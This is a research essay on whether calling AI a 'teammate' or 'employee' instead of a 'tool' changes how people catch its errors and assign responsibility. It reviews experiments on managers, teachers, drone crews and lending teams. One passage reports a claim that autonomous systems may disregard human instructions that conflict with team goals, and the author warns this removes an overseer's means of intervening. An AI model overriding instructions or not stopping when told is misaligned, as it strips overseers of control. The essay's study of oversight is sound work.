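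Rogelberg also reports that people in the AI employee group were 7% more worried about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In the March paper, how the AI was described had no significant effect on worries about job security. The paper does link talk of AI teammates to greater insecurity and lower trust, but only in the survey, where managers described how their own leaders talked about AI. Leaders may talk about AI teammates more in companies where staff already have reason to worry.

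### Does the second review make up for the weaker first one?

Kropp told Rogelberg that the extra requests for review amount to "passing the buck" and create more work for somebody else. But a second reviewer might also catch what the first one missed, so the documents could end up just as accurate. In the later version of their paper, Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe the second review or the final quality of the documents, though their figures allow a rough calculation.

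Suppose the first reviewer catches a share *R* of the errors, the reviewer escalates with probability *e*, and a second reviewer catches a share *r* of the errors that remain. The share of errors caught in the end is:

final recall = R + e × (1 − R) × r

In chart organisations, *R* was 0.37 for the tool and about 0.30 for ALEX-3, and *e* was 0.50 and 0.72. If the second reviewer is as good as a manager in the tool group, *r* is 0.37, which gives:

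tool: 0.37 + 0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.49

AI employee: 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37 = 0.49

The extra escalation only just makes up the whole loss, because 0.37 is almost exactly the break-even point. The AI employee's documents would come out ahead with a better second reviewer and behind with a worse one.

| Assumption about the second review | Final recall, AI tool | Final recall, AI employee |
|---|---|---|
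| Second reviewer catches 37% of remaining errors | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Second reviewer catches 30% of remaining errors | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Second reviewer catches 37% for the tool but 30% for the AI employee | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Second reviewer catches 37%, and 97% of documents get a second review | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The third row may be the most realistic. The second reviewer probably works for the same organisation and also knows ALEX-3 as an employee, so the description could weaken their checking as much as it weakened the first manager's. Both reviewers could check even less carefully if each assumes the other has been careful.

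The last row describes a firm in which a second review is routine. The compensation in the first row comes entirely from extra escalation, which can increase very little when nearly every document already gets a second review. The firm therefore misses about 5 more errors in every 100 because of the weaker first review. A careless first reviewer does more harm at firms that already require two signatures than you would expect from the first row.

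Even in the first row, the firm does more work for the same result. It carries out 172 reviews for every 100 sets of documents instead of 150, about 15% more, and half of the errors still get through.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer works on the same documents and that the two reviewers' successes are independent. But the errors left after one review are likely to be the harder ones, like those in the study by Beck and colleagues that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 60% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 14%. One reviewer would catch 37% overall, but a second would catch only about 29% of what was left. A careless first reviewer leaves more easy errors, so the second reviewer catches a slightly larger share of what is left, which narrows the gap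 between the tool and ALEX-3 again.

It also assumes that managers who escalate are no better or worse at finding errors than those who don't. If the weakest reviewers escalate most, the second review goes where it is most useful, and final recall is higher than these figures. The tickets encouraged weak reviewers to escalate, but most firms don't reward managers for admitting that they missed errors. A manager in an ordinary office might escalate because a budget is politically awkward, or not escalate for fear of looking weak.

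### Teachers and the harsh grade

Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two descriptions of an AI. A larger experiment compared an AI with a person and controlled the error more tightly. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a grade that a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had supposedly given to a piece of student work. The grade was always an incorrect 5 out of 10.

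Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject, with five answers and a list of which were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct and the student deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the student deserved 2. The teachers then entered the grade they thought was right. The researchers measured how far this was from the fair grade, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was off by 3 in either version.

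| Error in the suggested grade | Average gap, colleague | Average gap, AI | Estimated effect of "AI" (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI, which lowered the student's final grade by 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 10. Goulas and colleagues describe the gap as 22% larger for an AI's grade than for a colleague's. They get that figure by dividing the estimated effect, 0.30 points, by the average gap for a colleague's grade. The estimate adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their age, subject and usual leniency. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

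The label made no significant difference to how teachers handled the lenient error. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, published by one researcher's own university, accurately says that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whoever had supposedly given the grade. But the gaps were larger than for the harsh error under both labels, so teachers were more reluctant to remove unearned marks than to restore earned ones.

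The lenient result is also much less precise. Its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so that result alone can't show that teachers treat an AI's lenient errors differently from its harsh ones. But Goulas and colleagues also analysed the two versions together and report a statistically significant difference between them.

Goulas and colleagues' explanation, as Megalokonomou told Monash Business School, is that when an AI is "being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers rated whoever had given the grade on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. In the harsh version, the researchers attribute about 73% of the AI's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each share separately and the two ratings overlap.

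Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, although the difference was smaller in the harsh one. Greater perceived ability therefore can't be why teachers deferred more to the AI. Perceived ability could widen the gap in deference only if teachers corrected a grader less when they thought it less able, which is the reverse of the proposed explanation. The teachers also rated the grader after entering a grade, so some may have adjusted their opinion to fit what they had just done.

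The teachers' behavior is clearer than their reasons for it. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." The teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. A company that surveyed such teachers would probably conclude that they were not at risk of relying too much on AI.

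The effect of the harsh AI grade was significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. This difference in significance doesn't prove that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues note that some of the confidence intervals overlap, for example those for age, and advise caution. The Monash account nevertheless presents the results as a warning that the keenest users of AI may be the worst at catching its errors.

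Teachers had an unusually easy task, because the list told them which answers were right. A teacher who left the grade at 5 had the information needed to correct it on the screen. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of whether reviewers correct an error than of whether they find one, as a manager checking a budget must. Real grading involves more ambiguity and less time, which could make teachers rely on the AI more or trust their own judgement more. The teachers in the experiment also reviewed only one grade, so they had no chance to learn how reliable the grader was.

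Managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues caught about as many errors in ALEX-3's work as in Alex's, so the two experiments' results seem to conflict on whether people are more lenient toward an AI than toward a person. The direction of the errors may partly explain this. The teachers deferred to the AI only when it was strict, and an average over harsh and lenient grades would have hidden much of the effect. Managers might likewise accept an AI's unusually tight travel budget as rigorous but question a generous one, and a single F1 score for all the documents would not distinguish the two.

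## Can a team relationship make people better at catching errors?

People can be part of a team and still be careful. Airlines train first officers to question the captain, and crew members who watch one another can catch mistakes that each would miss alone. If calling an AI a "teammate" led people to question and watch it in the same way, the label could improve oversight.

### What good teammates do for each other

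In 2005, the psychologists Salas, Sims and Burke proposed five core components of human teamwork, two of which closely resemble oversight. Mutual performance monitoring means keeping track of teammates' work while doing your own, so that you notice their mistakes. It depends on knowing what each teammate is supposed to be doing, and on enough trust that people take monitoring as help rather than as an accusation. Backup behaviour means acting on what you notice, by giving feedback, helping with the task or taking it over. The other three components are leadership, adaptability and willingness to put the team's goals first.

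Airlines learned from accidents how important it is for crew members to speak up. In December 1978, a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not got their concern across. US investigators recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews and teach crews to be more assertive. In the training that developed from this, called crew resource management, people practise stating a concern plainly and repeating it if the captain doesn't respond.

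Rix argues that teamwork processes like these also appear between people and machines, but only when people see themselves as being in a team. This is the best argument for calling an AI a teammate, because a good teammate feels obliged to notice a colleague's mistakes and act on them, while a person using a tool may feel that their job is to operate it.

However, a manager reviewing ALEX-3's budgets outranks it and has no reason to fear its reaction, unlike a first officer, who may suspect a mistake and be afraid to say so. Lyons and colleagues suggest that people may even find it easier to report uncomfortable information to an autonomous system, since it won't judge them. The manager's main difficulty is noticing the wrong figure. Learning to be assertive doesn't help with that, though it might help a junior employee whose firm has told everyone to rely on the new system.

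### What would have to happen for the word to help

Calling an AI a teammate can help only if reviewers accept it as one, and they often don't. Rix describes a study in which researchers designed a writing system specifically to feel like a teammate, but only half of its users saw it as one.

For a team relationship to help reviewers catch more errors, they would also have to associate teammates with checking each other's work. They might instead associate them with dividing up the work, which is how social loafing starts. The association with checking would then have to make reviewers look harder, and they would have to know enough to recognise an error.

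The effect shrinks at each step because some reviewers may not accept the role, and some who do may not look harder. In a made-up example, if half of reviewers accept the role, half of those look harder as a result, and looking harder raises their recall from 0.40 to 0.60, average recall rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05. A gain of that size is outside the plausible range in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, where describing the AI as an employee changed recall by −0.003, with a standard error of 0.020. "Teammate" might improve recall more than "employee", although supervising someone's work seems, if anything, more natural with an employee.

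Good monitoring also requires knowing whom to watch. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones photographed vehicles, and software labelled each vehicle as friendly or enemy. Students could look at each photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students, one drone's labels were right only 70% of the time, while the other three drones' were always right.

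Students who did not know the accuracy rates trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Those who knew the rates and got feedback after each answer trusted the unreliable drone less, but they did not perform better. People who think of several AI agents as one team may also check them all equally, even when one agent needs most of the checking.

### A missile defence game with a tool or a teammate

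Two experiments come closest to separating the word "teammate" from a fuller team relationship. Walliser reported them in a 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, and published them with Shaw and colleagues as a journal article in 2019. Participants worked with a partner to defend a group of ships from incoming missiles in a game designed to train US Navy personnel. Some saw their partner sitting at a second computer. Others saw the second computer switched on with nobody at it, and believed their partner was autonomous.

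The first experiment had 60 participants, 15 in each of four groups. The researchers described the partner, whether human or autonomous, as either a teammate or a tool. People with a "teammate" heard that they were playing a multiplayer game and should aim for the best possible team performance. People with a "tool" heard that they could direct their partner or bypass it. The researchers therefore varied both what they called the partner and how they told people to treat it.

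The second experiment, also with 60 participants, again used human and autonomous partners, but compared two ways of getting to know them. One group played Quadra, a cooperative version of Tetris, with their partner. The other group did a formal team-building exercise in which they set goals and clarified who would do what.

| | "Teammate" compared with "tool" | Team-building exercise compared with a puzzle game |
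|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 60 |
| Questionnaire measures that improved | 6 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Performance in the missile game | No significant difference | Higher on all three scores |

With both human and autonomous partners, the teammate framing increased trust, confidence, cohesion and people's sense that they and their partner shared goals, depended on each other and were similar. Walliser reports that it also improved how people behaved toward their partner, but scores did not improve significantly. The formal exercise improved scores as well as attitudes and behavior.

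With 30 people on each side of the comparison, the framing experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in scores of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the team-building experiment was the same size and did find a difference, so the exercise probably had a larger effect than the framing.

Shaw concludes that improving the social relationship between people and machines can make them perform better together. I think the exercise could also have helped for a less social reason. Setting goals and dividing up responsibilities is a form of planning, and people who plan tend to do better at a complicated game whether or not they feel close to their partner. The puzzle game was the more purely social activity, and the people who played it did worse. An experiment that asked people to make the same plan for using a "tool" would help show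 whether the team relationship mattered.

Communication was harder to change. In both experiments, people communicated differently with a partner they thought was autonomous than with a human, and Walliser suggests that changing this may take team training. Neither experiment counted how many of the partner's mistakes people caught. A higher score doesn't show that people monitored their partner more closely, because players could also score more points by shooting down missiles faster.

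### Stepping in can be backup or distrust

Another of Shaw's experiments did record how often people stepped in. Thirty participants each used four drones to defend a zone from enemies, while an "autonomous team member" defended the neighboring zone with four drones of its own. Everyone received $50 at the start. Participants who scored too few points would lose $10 if they were in the low-risk group and $40 if they were in the high-risk group.

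People with more at stake stepped into their partner's zone more often and let fewer enemies through, but their scores were not significantly higher. Shaw treats each intervention as a sign of low trust and concludes that people may rely on automation too little when the stakes are high. The same action would be backup behaviour in Salas and colleagues' terms.

The scoring rules show when stepping in was worthwhile. A participant earned 50 points if the partner destroyed a dangerous enemy in the partner's own zone, but only 30 for destroying it there themselves. If the enemy got through, the participant lost 30. Let *q* be the chance that the partner would miss the enemy, and assume that the participant never misses. Stepping in is then better if:

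30 > 50 × (1 − *q*) − 30 × *q*

This simplifies to *q* > 0.25. The threshold is the same for less dangerous enemies, which were worth half as many points. Participants should therefore have stepped in only when their partner had more than a one in four chance of missing an enemy, and even less often if doing so left their own zone undefended.

A firm that wants its staff to back up an AI has to decide where to set that threshold. In this game, the loss from a missed enemy was never greater than the gain from a successful defence, so frequent interventions were wasteful unless the partner was unreliable. For a drug dose or a large payment, where one missed error can do far more harm than many unnecessary checks, the threshold would be much lower. In those cases, a team relationship that led people to step in less would be harmful, even if it raised their trust and made the work smoother.

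### Why drone crews told an artificial pilot less

Researchers at Arizona State University ran a series of experiments on what crews say to each other, using a simulated drone that takes three people to operate. The navigator knows the route and its restrictions, the pilot controls altitude and airspeed, and the photographer takes pictures of the targets. They communicate by text message.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues reported a version in 2018 in which ten crews had a "synthetic teammate" as their pilot, a computer model of human thinking that could fly the drone and exchange messages. Another ten crews had an ordinary participant as pilot, and ten had an experimenter who was good at coordinating the others. Crews with the synthetic pilot performed about as well overall as those with an ordinary participant, and crews with the experimenter performed best.

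The artificial pilot affected communication more. Demir, McNeese and Cooke reported in 2017 that crews with this pilot volunteered and requested less information than all-human crews. Crews that volunteered more tended to be more aware of changes in their situation and to perform better. Lyons and colleagues write that human teams also generally do better when members offer information before anyone asks for it.

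The pilot's limitations were partly responsible, because it was poor at anticipating what the others needed to know. But people's beliefs seem to matter too. Rix cites studies in which communication and coordination got worse when people thought their teammate was artificial, even though the teammate was a hidden human. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* used a similar deception with 46 all-human teams, and the members' accounts of the teamwork varied with what they believed about their teammates.

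Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, also kept the partner's performance constant. Pairs of participants searched a virtual building for victims with a navigator. The navigator was either a researcher posing as a participant or a robot that a researcher secretly controlled. Teams trusted the two navigators about equally, but recordings of brain activity suggested that working with the robot impaired the mission commander's social thinking. The recordings can't show whether commanders watched the robot less closely.

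The drone crews had a shared goal, distinct roles and a task that required everyone, which is most of what researchers look for in a human-AI team. People still told the artificial pilot less than they told a human one. Calling a system a teammate, or even making it one in this sense, doesn't guarantee that people will speak up to it as they would to a person.

These results are limited evidence about oversight, because telling a pilot about an altitude restriction is different from checking the pilot's work, though both involve volunteering something useful. The artificial pilot's conversation was also very limited compared with current language models, which can ask questions and explain what they are doing. Crews might talk more freely to a language model, but the studies with hidden humans suggest that some of the difference would remain.

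An organisation also can't judge a team's performance by whether its members feel that they understand each other. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared all-human teams with mixed teams of people and AI in a simulated emergency response task. The mixed teams scored higher, but their members rated the team's shared understanding 58% lower. Teams of only AI agents scored highest, so the AI's skill at the task probably contributed a lot to the mixed teams' success.

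### What training can add

Some of the best evidence for a benefit comes from the same drone simulation. In an experiment first published in 2021, Johnson, Demir and colleagues trained 30 crews in one of three ways before their missions. A researcher played the supposedly autonomous pilot. During the missions, the researchers introduced failures, including some in the pilot's behaviour.

Some crews received training that got them used to exchanging information at the right time. They later anticipated each other's needs more, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. Other crews learned about the pilot's shortcomings. Their trust held up better over time, but they did not perform better than crews with ordinary training. All the crews had the same kind of teammate, so the benefit came from the coordination training rather than from the word "teammate".

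This is close to the evidence that the case for teammate framing needs, but overcoming failures isn't quite the same as catching errors. The training could have helped crews notice failures sooner (detection), recover better once everyone knew something was wrong (intervention), or both. Drone crews also get quick feedback because a bad turn soon shows up on the screen, while a manager may not discover a wrong budget figure for months.

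Training in how to use an AI has had less consistent effects. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilot studies with an open-ended design task. People who received early guidance on using the AI's help teamed with it much more robustly than people who learned at their own pace, but they did not perform better. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a logistics task, again found more robust teaming among people given early guidance, who also tended to score higher. The guidance covered how to use the AI, and training people when to doubt it might have quite different results.

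No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that team framing or team training increases the share of an AI's errors that people catch. Researchers are still working on the training. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026), for example, investigates whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills for collaborating with AI agents. Better collaboration could include checking for errors more carefully, but a team can also collaborate smoothly because its members don't question each other's work.

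### The dispute over the metaphor

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to think of machines as teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to two computing pioneers. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as something like a colleague that would join people in making decisions, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to augment people's abilities.

In a 2004 article, Klein, Woods and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They used the phrase for a machine that would be predictable, let people redirect it, make its status and intentions clear, and help maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that teammates share. Such a machine would be easier to oversee whatever its owner called it, and calling a machine a teammate when it lacked these qualities would hide that it was a poor team player.

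In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), Groom and Nass were more sceptical. Nass had helped run the 1996 experiment with the blue computer, but he and Groom now argued that robots lacked what teammates need, such as shared goals, shared mental models and mutual trust. They drew a parallel with dog handlers. As the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *TG of the Month* explains, people often supervise the animals they work with, so a human-animal team may be a better model than a team of equals. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on the same society's forum, one researcher writes that supporters of machine teammates also often point to search and rescue teams that pair people with dogs.

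Shaw replies that technology has advanced since 2007, and that autonomous systems can now share a team's goals and even disregard a person's instructions that conflict with them. These abilities may answer the objection that machines can't be teammates, but they make the metaphor less attractive to anyone responsible for oversight. A human colleague who refuses a bad order can be a valuable safeguard, but if software doesn't stop when told to, the overseer has lost the most important means of intervening.

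The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build "supertools", which greatly extend what people can do while leaving them in control. He worries that designers who imitate human teammates will neglect what computers do differently and better, such as searching huge databases, and will blur the user's responsibility for the result. Shneiderman has held a similar position since at least 1997. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls debating Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted software agents that took the initiative because they knew their users' interests, while he wanted users to understand and control their software. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni objects to the language of teamwork. "When we say 'partner', we anthropomorphize AI and that's a mistake," he says in *Can AI Make the Team*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

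Defenders of teaming don't necessarily want people to see AI as humanlike. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* says that viewing AI as a prospective teammate does not imply humanlike agency, and that it highlights the need to settle who has authority and responsibility. This use of the word is sensible among researchers, who can define it as they like. It is less reassuring in a workplace, since participants in experiments by Harris-Watson and colleagues attributed more agency to an AI when it was called a "teammate" and they had no definition that ruled this out.

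Some of the disagreement may come from people having different kinds of AI system in mind. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), nearly half of the experiments Hughes and Habli reviewed involved what they call an assistant, where one person works with one AI, the two take turns and the person always starts. Hughes and Habli point out that in some of these "teams", the human stays in control throughout and makes the final decision. Shneiderman could accept many such systems without changing his view of AI teammates.

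Other researchers have tried to get away from the words "tool" and "teammate". *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes the "sidekick", which can do some work itself and help someone else with theirs, and applies the idea to aircraft maintenance and missile defence. A collection of essays in the June 2026 issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* keeps both terms but asks *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). The word "more" is useful because it allows a system to be like a teammate in some respects and a tool in others. For example, a designer could have an AI volunteer its doubts, as a good teammate would, and still make it stop at once when somebody presses a button.

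On present evidence, calling an AI a teammate does little by itself to improve oversight, and clear roles and practice in communicating are more promising. Interdependence is more doubtful. Depending on a partner can give people a reason to check for its mistakes, but it can also make them more willing to agree with it. In the 1996 experiment, students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer moved their own rankings closer to the computer's.

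Researchers could test the effects of the label and the training in one experiment. Half of the reviewers would read that a "tool" had drafted a document and half that a "teammate" had, in otherwise identical descriptions. Half of each group would practise questioning the system's output, and then everyone would review the same planted errors. If the trained reviewers caught more errors under both labels, a company could get this benefit of good teamwork while still calling its software a tool.

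## Who is held responsible when the team gets it wrong

Even well-trained reviewers miss some errors, and somebody has to answer for them. Suppose Heath Ledger, the imaginary AI employee in accounts payable, matches an invoice to the wrong purchase order, a manager approves the payment, and the firm pays the supplier twice. Asking who is responsible could mean any of four things.

Causal responsibility concerns what led to the outcome. The wrong match and the approval both contributed, and so did the supplier if it sent the invoice twice. Blame is a judgement that someone deserves criticism, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on the causes. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that the job is theirs to do well. A manager may have or lack it long before anything goes wrong.

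The fourth kind, enforceable accountability, can fall only on people and organisations. Kropp told Fortune (2026) that an AI "can't be hired or fired" and that "there's no performance reviews for AI." Some firms do set targets for their AI agents. A logistics executive told Wiles and colleagues that the company's AI "team member" has performance indicators to hit "just like anyone else." If it misses them, the firm might fix or replace the software, but the software has no career or bonus to lose. Wiles and colleagues call the difference between perceived and enforceable accountability an "accountability wedge".

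An organisation can set enforceable rules in advance about who is accountable, as armed forces do through command responsibility, but it has much less control over whom people blame and how responsible they feel.

### Two predictions about a machine teammate

One prediction is that people will take less responsibility for failures when an AI is called a teammate, because a teammate can be blamed. People tend to protect their self-image by blaming others for failures, and earlier research found that they readily blame algorithms.

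The rival prediction is that people will assign most of the responsibility to the human, because they see a machine as unfree. We usually blame someone less if orders or a narrow role left them little choice. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal, for example, the mechanics who had acted under pressure received less blame than the executives. A machine works within instructions and limits set by people, so it resembles an employee who can only follow orders, while its human partner could have questioned or overruled the decision.

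### When a lending team causes harm

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues tested these predictions in four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank, in which a human worked with either an AI system or another human. An internal audit then found that the team had made a harmful mistake but did not identify which member had caused it.

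Participants used sliders to assign responsibility, with higher scores putting more of it on the human. In some versions the human was another employee, and in others participants imagined themselves as the human.

| Study and mistake | Whose responsibility | Human partner | AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 40.81 | 47.81 | 7.00 |
| 2: Falsified financial information | Another employee's | 51.42 | 64.59 | 13.17 |
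| 2: Wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 53.83 | 64.96 | 11.13 |
| 3: Loans too large to repay | Participant's own | 48.49 | 58.85 | 10.36 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending | Another employee's | 55.08 | 64.10 | 9.02 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 45.30 | 55.64 | 10.34 |

Participants held the human more responsible with an AI partner in every comparison. The largest difference was 13 points in the paper's detailed results, which fits its overall estimate for that study, although its summary says 14. The seriousness of the mistake made little difference. Participants treated wrong file numbers, which only forced another team to work overtime, much like falsified financial records.

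People with a human partner tended to take slightly less than half of the responsibility, as you would expect of people protecting their self-image. With an AI partner, they took more than half in two of the three studies. The results did not support one explanation Nyilasy and colleagues considered, that people took the blame because working with AI threatened their sense of worth. People with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility.

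People's answers varied much more when one team member was an AI than when both were human, in which case most answers fell near the middle. In the third study, people with an AI partner gave themselves more responsibility on average, but if their answers followed a bell curve, about a third gave the AI more than they gave themselves.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, but they have published the data. Chance is unlikely to explain a result found four times, but every study used a bank's lending team, so the result may not hold in other settings. The cases were also imaginary, so participants could admit fault without consequences, while a real loan officer might lose a job for it.

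The sliders also let people assign responsibility only to the two team members. Someone who thought the bank had bought a bad system, or that the system's developer had trained it on biased data, had no way to say so. They might have moved the slider towards the human simply because people in general seemed more at fault than software.

### Freedom to act seems to matter more than having a mind

In the second study, participants also judged which team member had more autonomy. They saw the human as considerably more autonomous than an AI partner, and people who saw a larger difference gave the human more responsibility. The statistical model estimates how much of the effect passes through autonomy by multiplying two numbers:

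17.62 points more autonomy × 0.30 points of responsibility per point of autonomy ≈ 5.3 points

Perceived autonomy accounts for about 44% of the total effect of 12.15 points. In the fourth study, participants rated whether the partner could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They rated the AI much lower than the human colleague on these abilities, but the ratings did not explain how they assigned responsibility.

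An AI might be able to recognise a fraudulent invoice but have no authority to reject it. If people assign responsibility according to what an AI is free to do, rather than what it is able to do, a "teammate" label that makes it seem cleverer won't necessarily shift any blame to it, but a job description that lets it approve payments might.

The evidence that autonomy explains responsibility judgments is limited. The researchers did not vary how much autonomy the AI had, so the link is a correlation. Participants also rated autonomy and responsibility on the same kind of slider, with one team member at each end, so anyone inclined to push one slider towards the human may have pushed the other the same way. The questions about the mind appeared in a different study and used a seven-point scale about the partner alone. These differences in measurement may have made autonomy look like a better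 explanation than it is.

### A robot's appearance and rank

Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, studied responsibility by having 292 students collect parts from a storeroom with a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was and carried the bins. Chip was a man, a robot with a face and a baseball cap, or the same robot in a silver metal casing. The man who played the human Chip also secretly controlled and spoke for both versions of the robot.

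The instructions called Chip the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. Afterwards every pair received the same invented scores, between 72% and 100%, so that every student had both successes and failures to account for. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible they felt for doing the job well.

| Chip's rank | Human | Humanlike robot | Machine-like robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.65 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
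| Peer | 4.85 | 4.68 | 4.92 |
| Supervisor | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| All ranks | 4.81 | 4.64 | 5.02 |

Students felt about as responsible with a robot (4.83 on average) as with a human. They felt significantly more responsible with the machine-like robot than with the humanlike one, and most responsible when the machine-like robot was their subordinate, which is the version closest to a tool. A company that wants its staff to feel responsible for the work may therefore do better with a machine-like robot that clearly ranks below them. However, people in a pilot study rated the "humanlike" robot only 3.69 out of 7 for human likeness, against 2.90 for the machine-like one.

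Rank had a clearer effect on blame. Students blamed robot supervisors more than robot peers or subordinates (3.83, 3.07 and 3.13) and gave them less credit. Rank did not significantly change how responsible the students felt. Hinds and colleagues compare this to the *Dilbert* cartoons, in which the boss gets the blame for everything. Their robot supervisor had a title but no chance to show special skill, so people might judge an obviously competent one less harshly.

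Felt responsibility and blame were only weakly related in this experiment (a correlation of −0.15), so staff who blame an AI for mistakes may still feel responsible themselves. Felt responsibility was almost unrelated to how much students relied on Chip when something was unclear (−0.06). Staff who say they feel responsible for an AI's work may therefore still follow its advice without much thought.

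### How describing AI as an agent can move a fine

Blame can shift from the user of an AI system to someone other than the machine. In 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose published code Obvious had apparently adapted, received nothing, and much of the publicity credited the AI.

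Epstein, Levine and colleagues used a similar story in an experiment in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). Participants read about AI-generated art that either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to a fine. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other as an artist in its own right.

When the AI was described as an "agent", participants gave more responsibility to it and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They then divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, since an AI can't pay a fine. Describing the AI as an agent reduced the artist's share and increased the technologist's. Under both descriptions, participants held the artist more accountable than any other person.

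A manager who uses an AI system is in roughly the artist's position, and the company that built it is in the technologist's. Calling the system an employee might therefore lead people to blame the developer rather than the manager, which would sometimes be fair. But the two stories differed in more than one word, and a reader could reasonably conclude that an artist who uses a tool does more of the work than one who starts an AI artist.

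In an earlier study in the same paper, participants who saw the AI as more humanlike held both the AI and the technologist more responsible, but held the artist no less responsible. People can therefore assign more responsibility to one party without taking it from another. A slider between a human and an AI cannot record such an answer, because every point given to one is taken from the other.

### Why the managers and the bank teams seem to disagree

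In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers whose organisations already had AI on the org chart took about 9 points less accountability for a document when it was drafted by an AI employee rather than an AI tool. In the lending studies, however, participants took more responsibility when their partner was an AI. These results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, while the 9-point fall comes from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. Both results would occur if people felt most responsible for work done with a tool, less responsible for an AI employee's work, and least responsible for a human employee's.

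Managers who had supposedly given responsibility away kept about as much of it, relative to the AI, as the lending participants who had supposedly taken on too much. In organisations with AI on the chart, managers who read about ALEX-3 gave themselves about 42 of the 100 points and the AI about 27. Counting only those points, the managers took about 61% of the responsibility, compared with 73% in the tool group. In the third and fourth lending studies, people with an AI partner took 59% and 56%.

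This doesn't explain the comparison with Alex, the human employee. Where AI was not on the chart, managers took slightly more accountability for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's, which is consistent with the lending studies, though the difference was not significant. They took less for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's where AI was on the chart. If that reversal is real, the workplace must also affect how much accountability managers take.

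One possible reason is that an AI agent seems freer to act when a firm gives it a job description and a place on the organization chart. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found could reverse when an AI has broad delegated authority. Wiles and colleagues did not measure how autonomous managers thought ALEX-3 was, so this explanation remains a guess.

Timing may also matter. The managers answered after reviewing documents, when as far as they knew no harm had occurred, whereas the lending participants already knew that an audit had traced harm to their team. Before a mistake comes to light, responsibility depends partly on whose job it is to check. Afterwards, people ask who could have prevented the harm, and a human who could have overruled the AI is an obvious answer.

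One experiment could test all of these explanations. Managers would review identical documents described as drafted by an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. They would divide responsibility among the same list of parties when they signed off, and again after learning that an error they had missed had caused harm. The list would need a separate entry for the drafter, even a human one. Researchers would recruit half of the managers from organisations that include AI on their organisation chart, and would vary whether the drafter could act without approval.

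If the choice of comparison explains the conflict, managers would take the most responsibility for the tool's work and the least for the human's. If timing explains it, the same managers would take more responsibility for the AI employee's work after the harm than they did at sign-off. If the workplace explains it, the results would differ between the two kinds of organisation even when measured at the same point.

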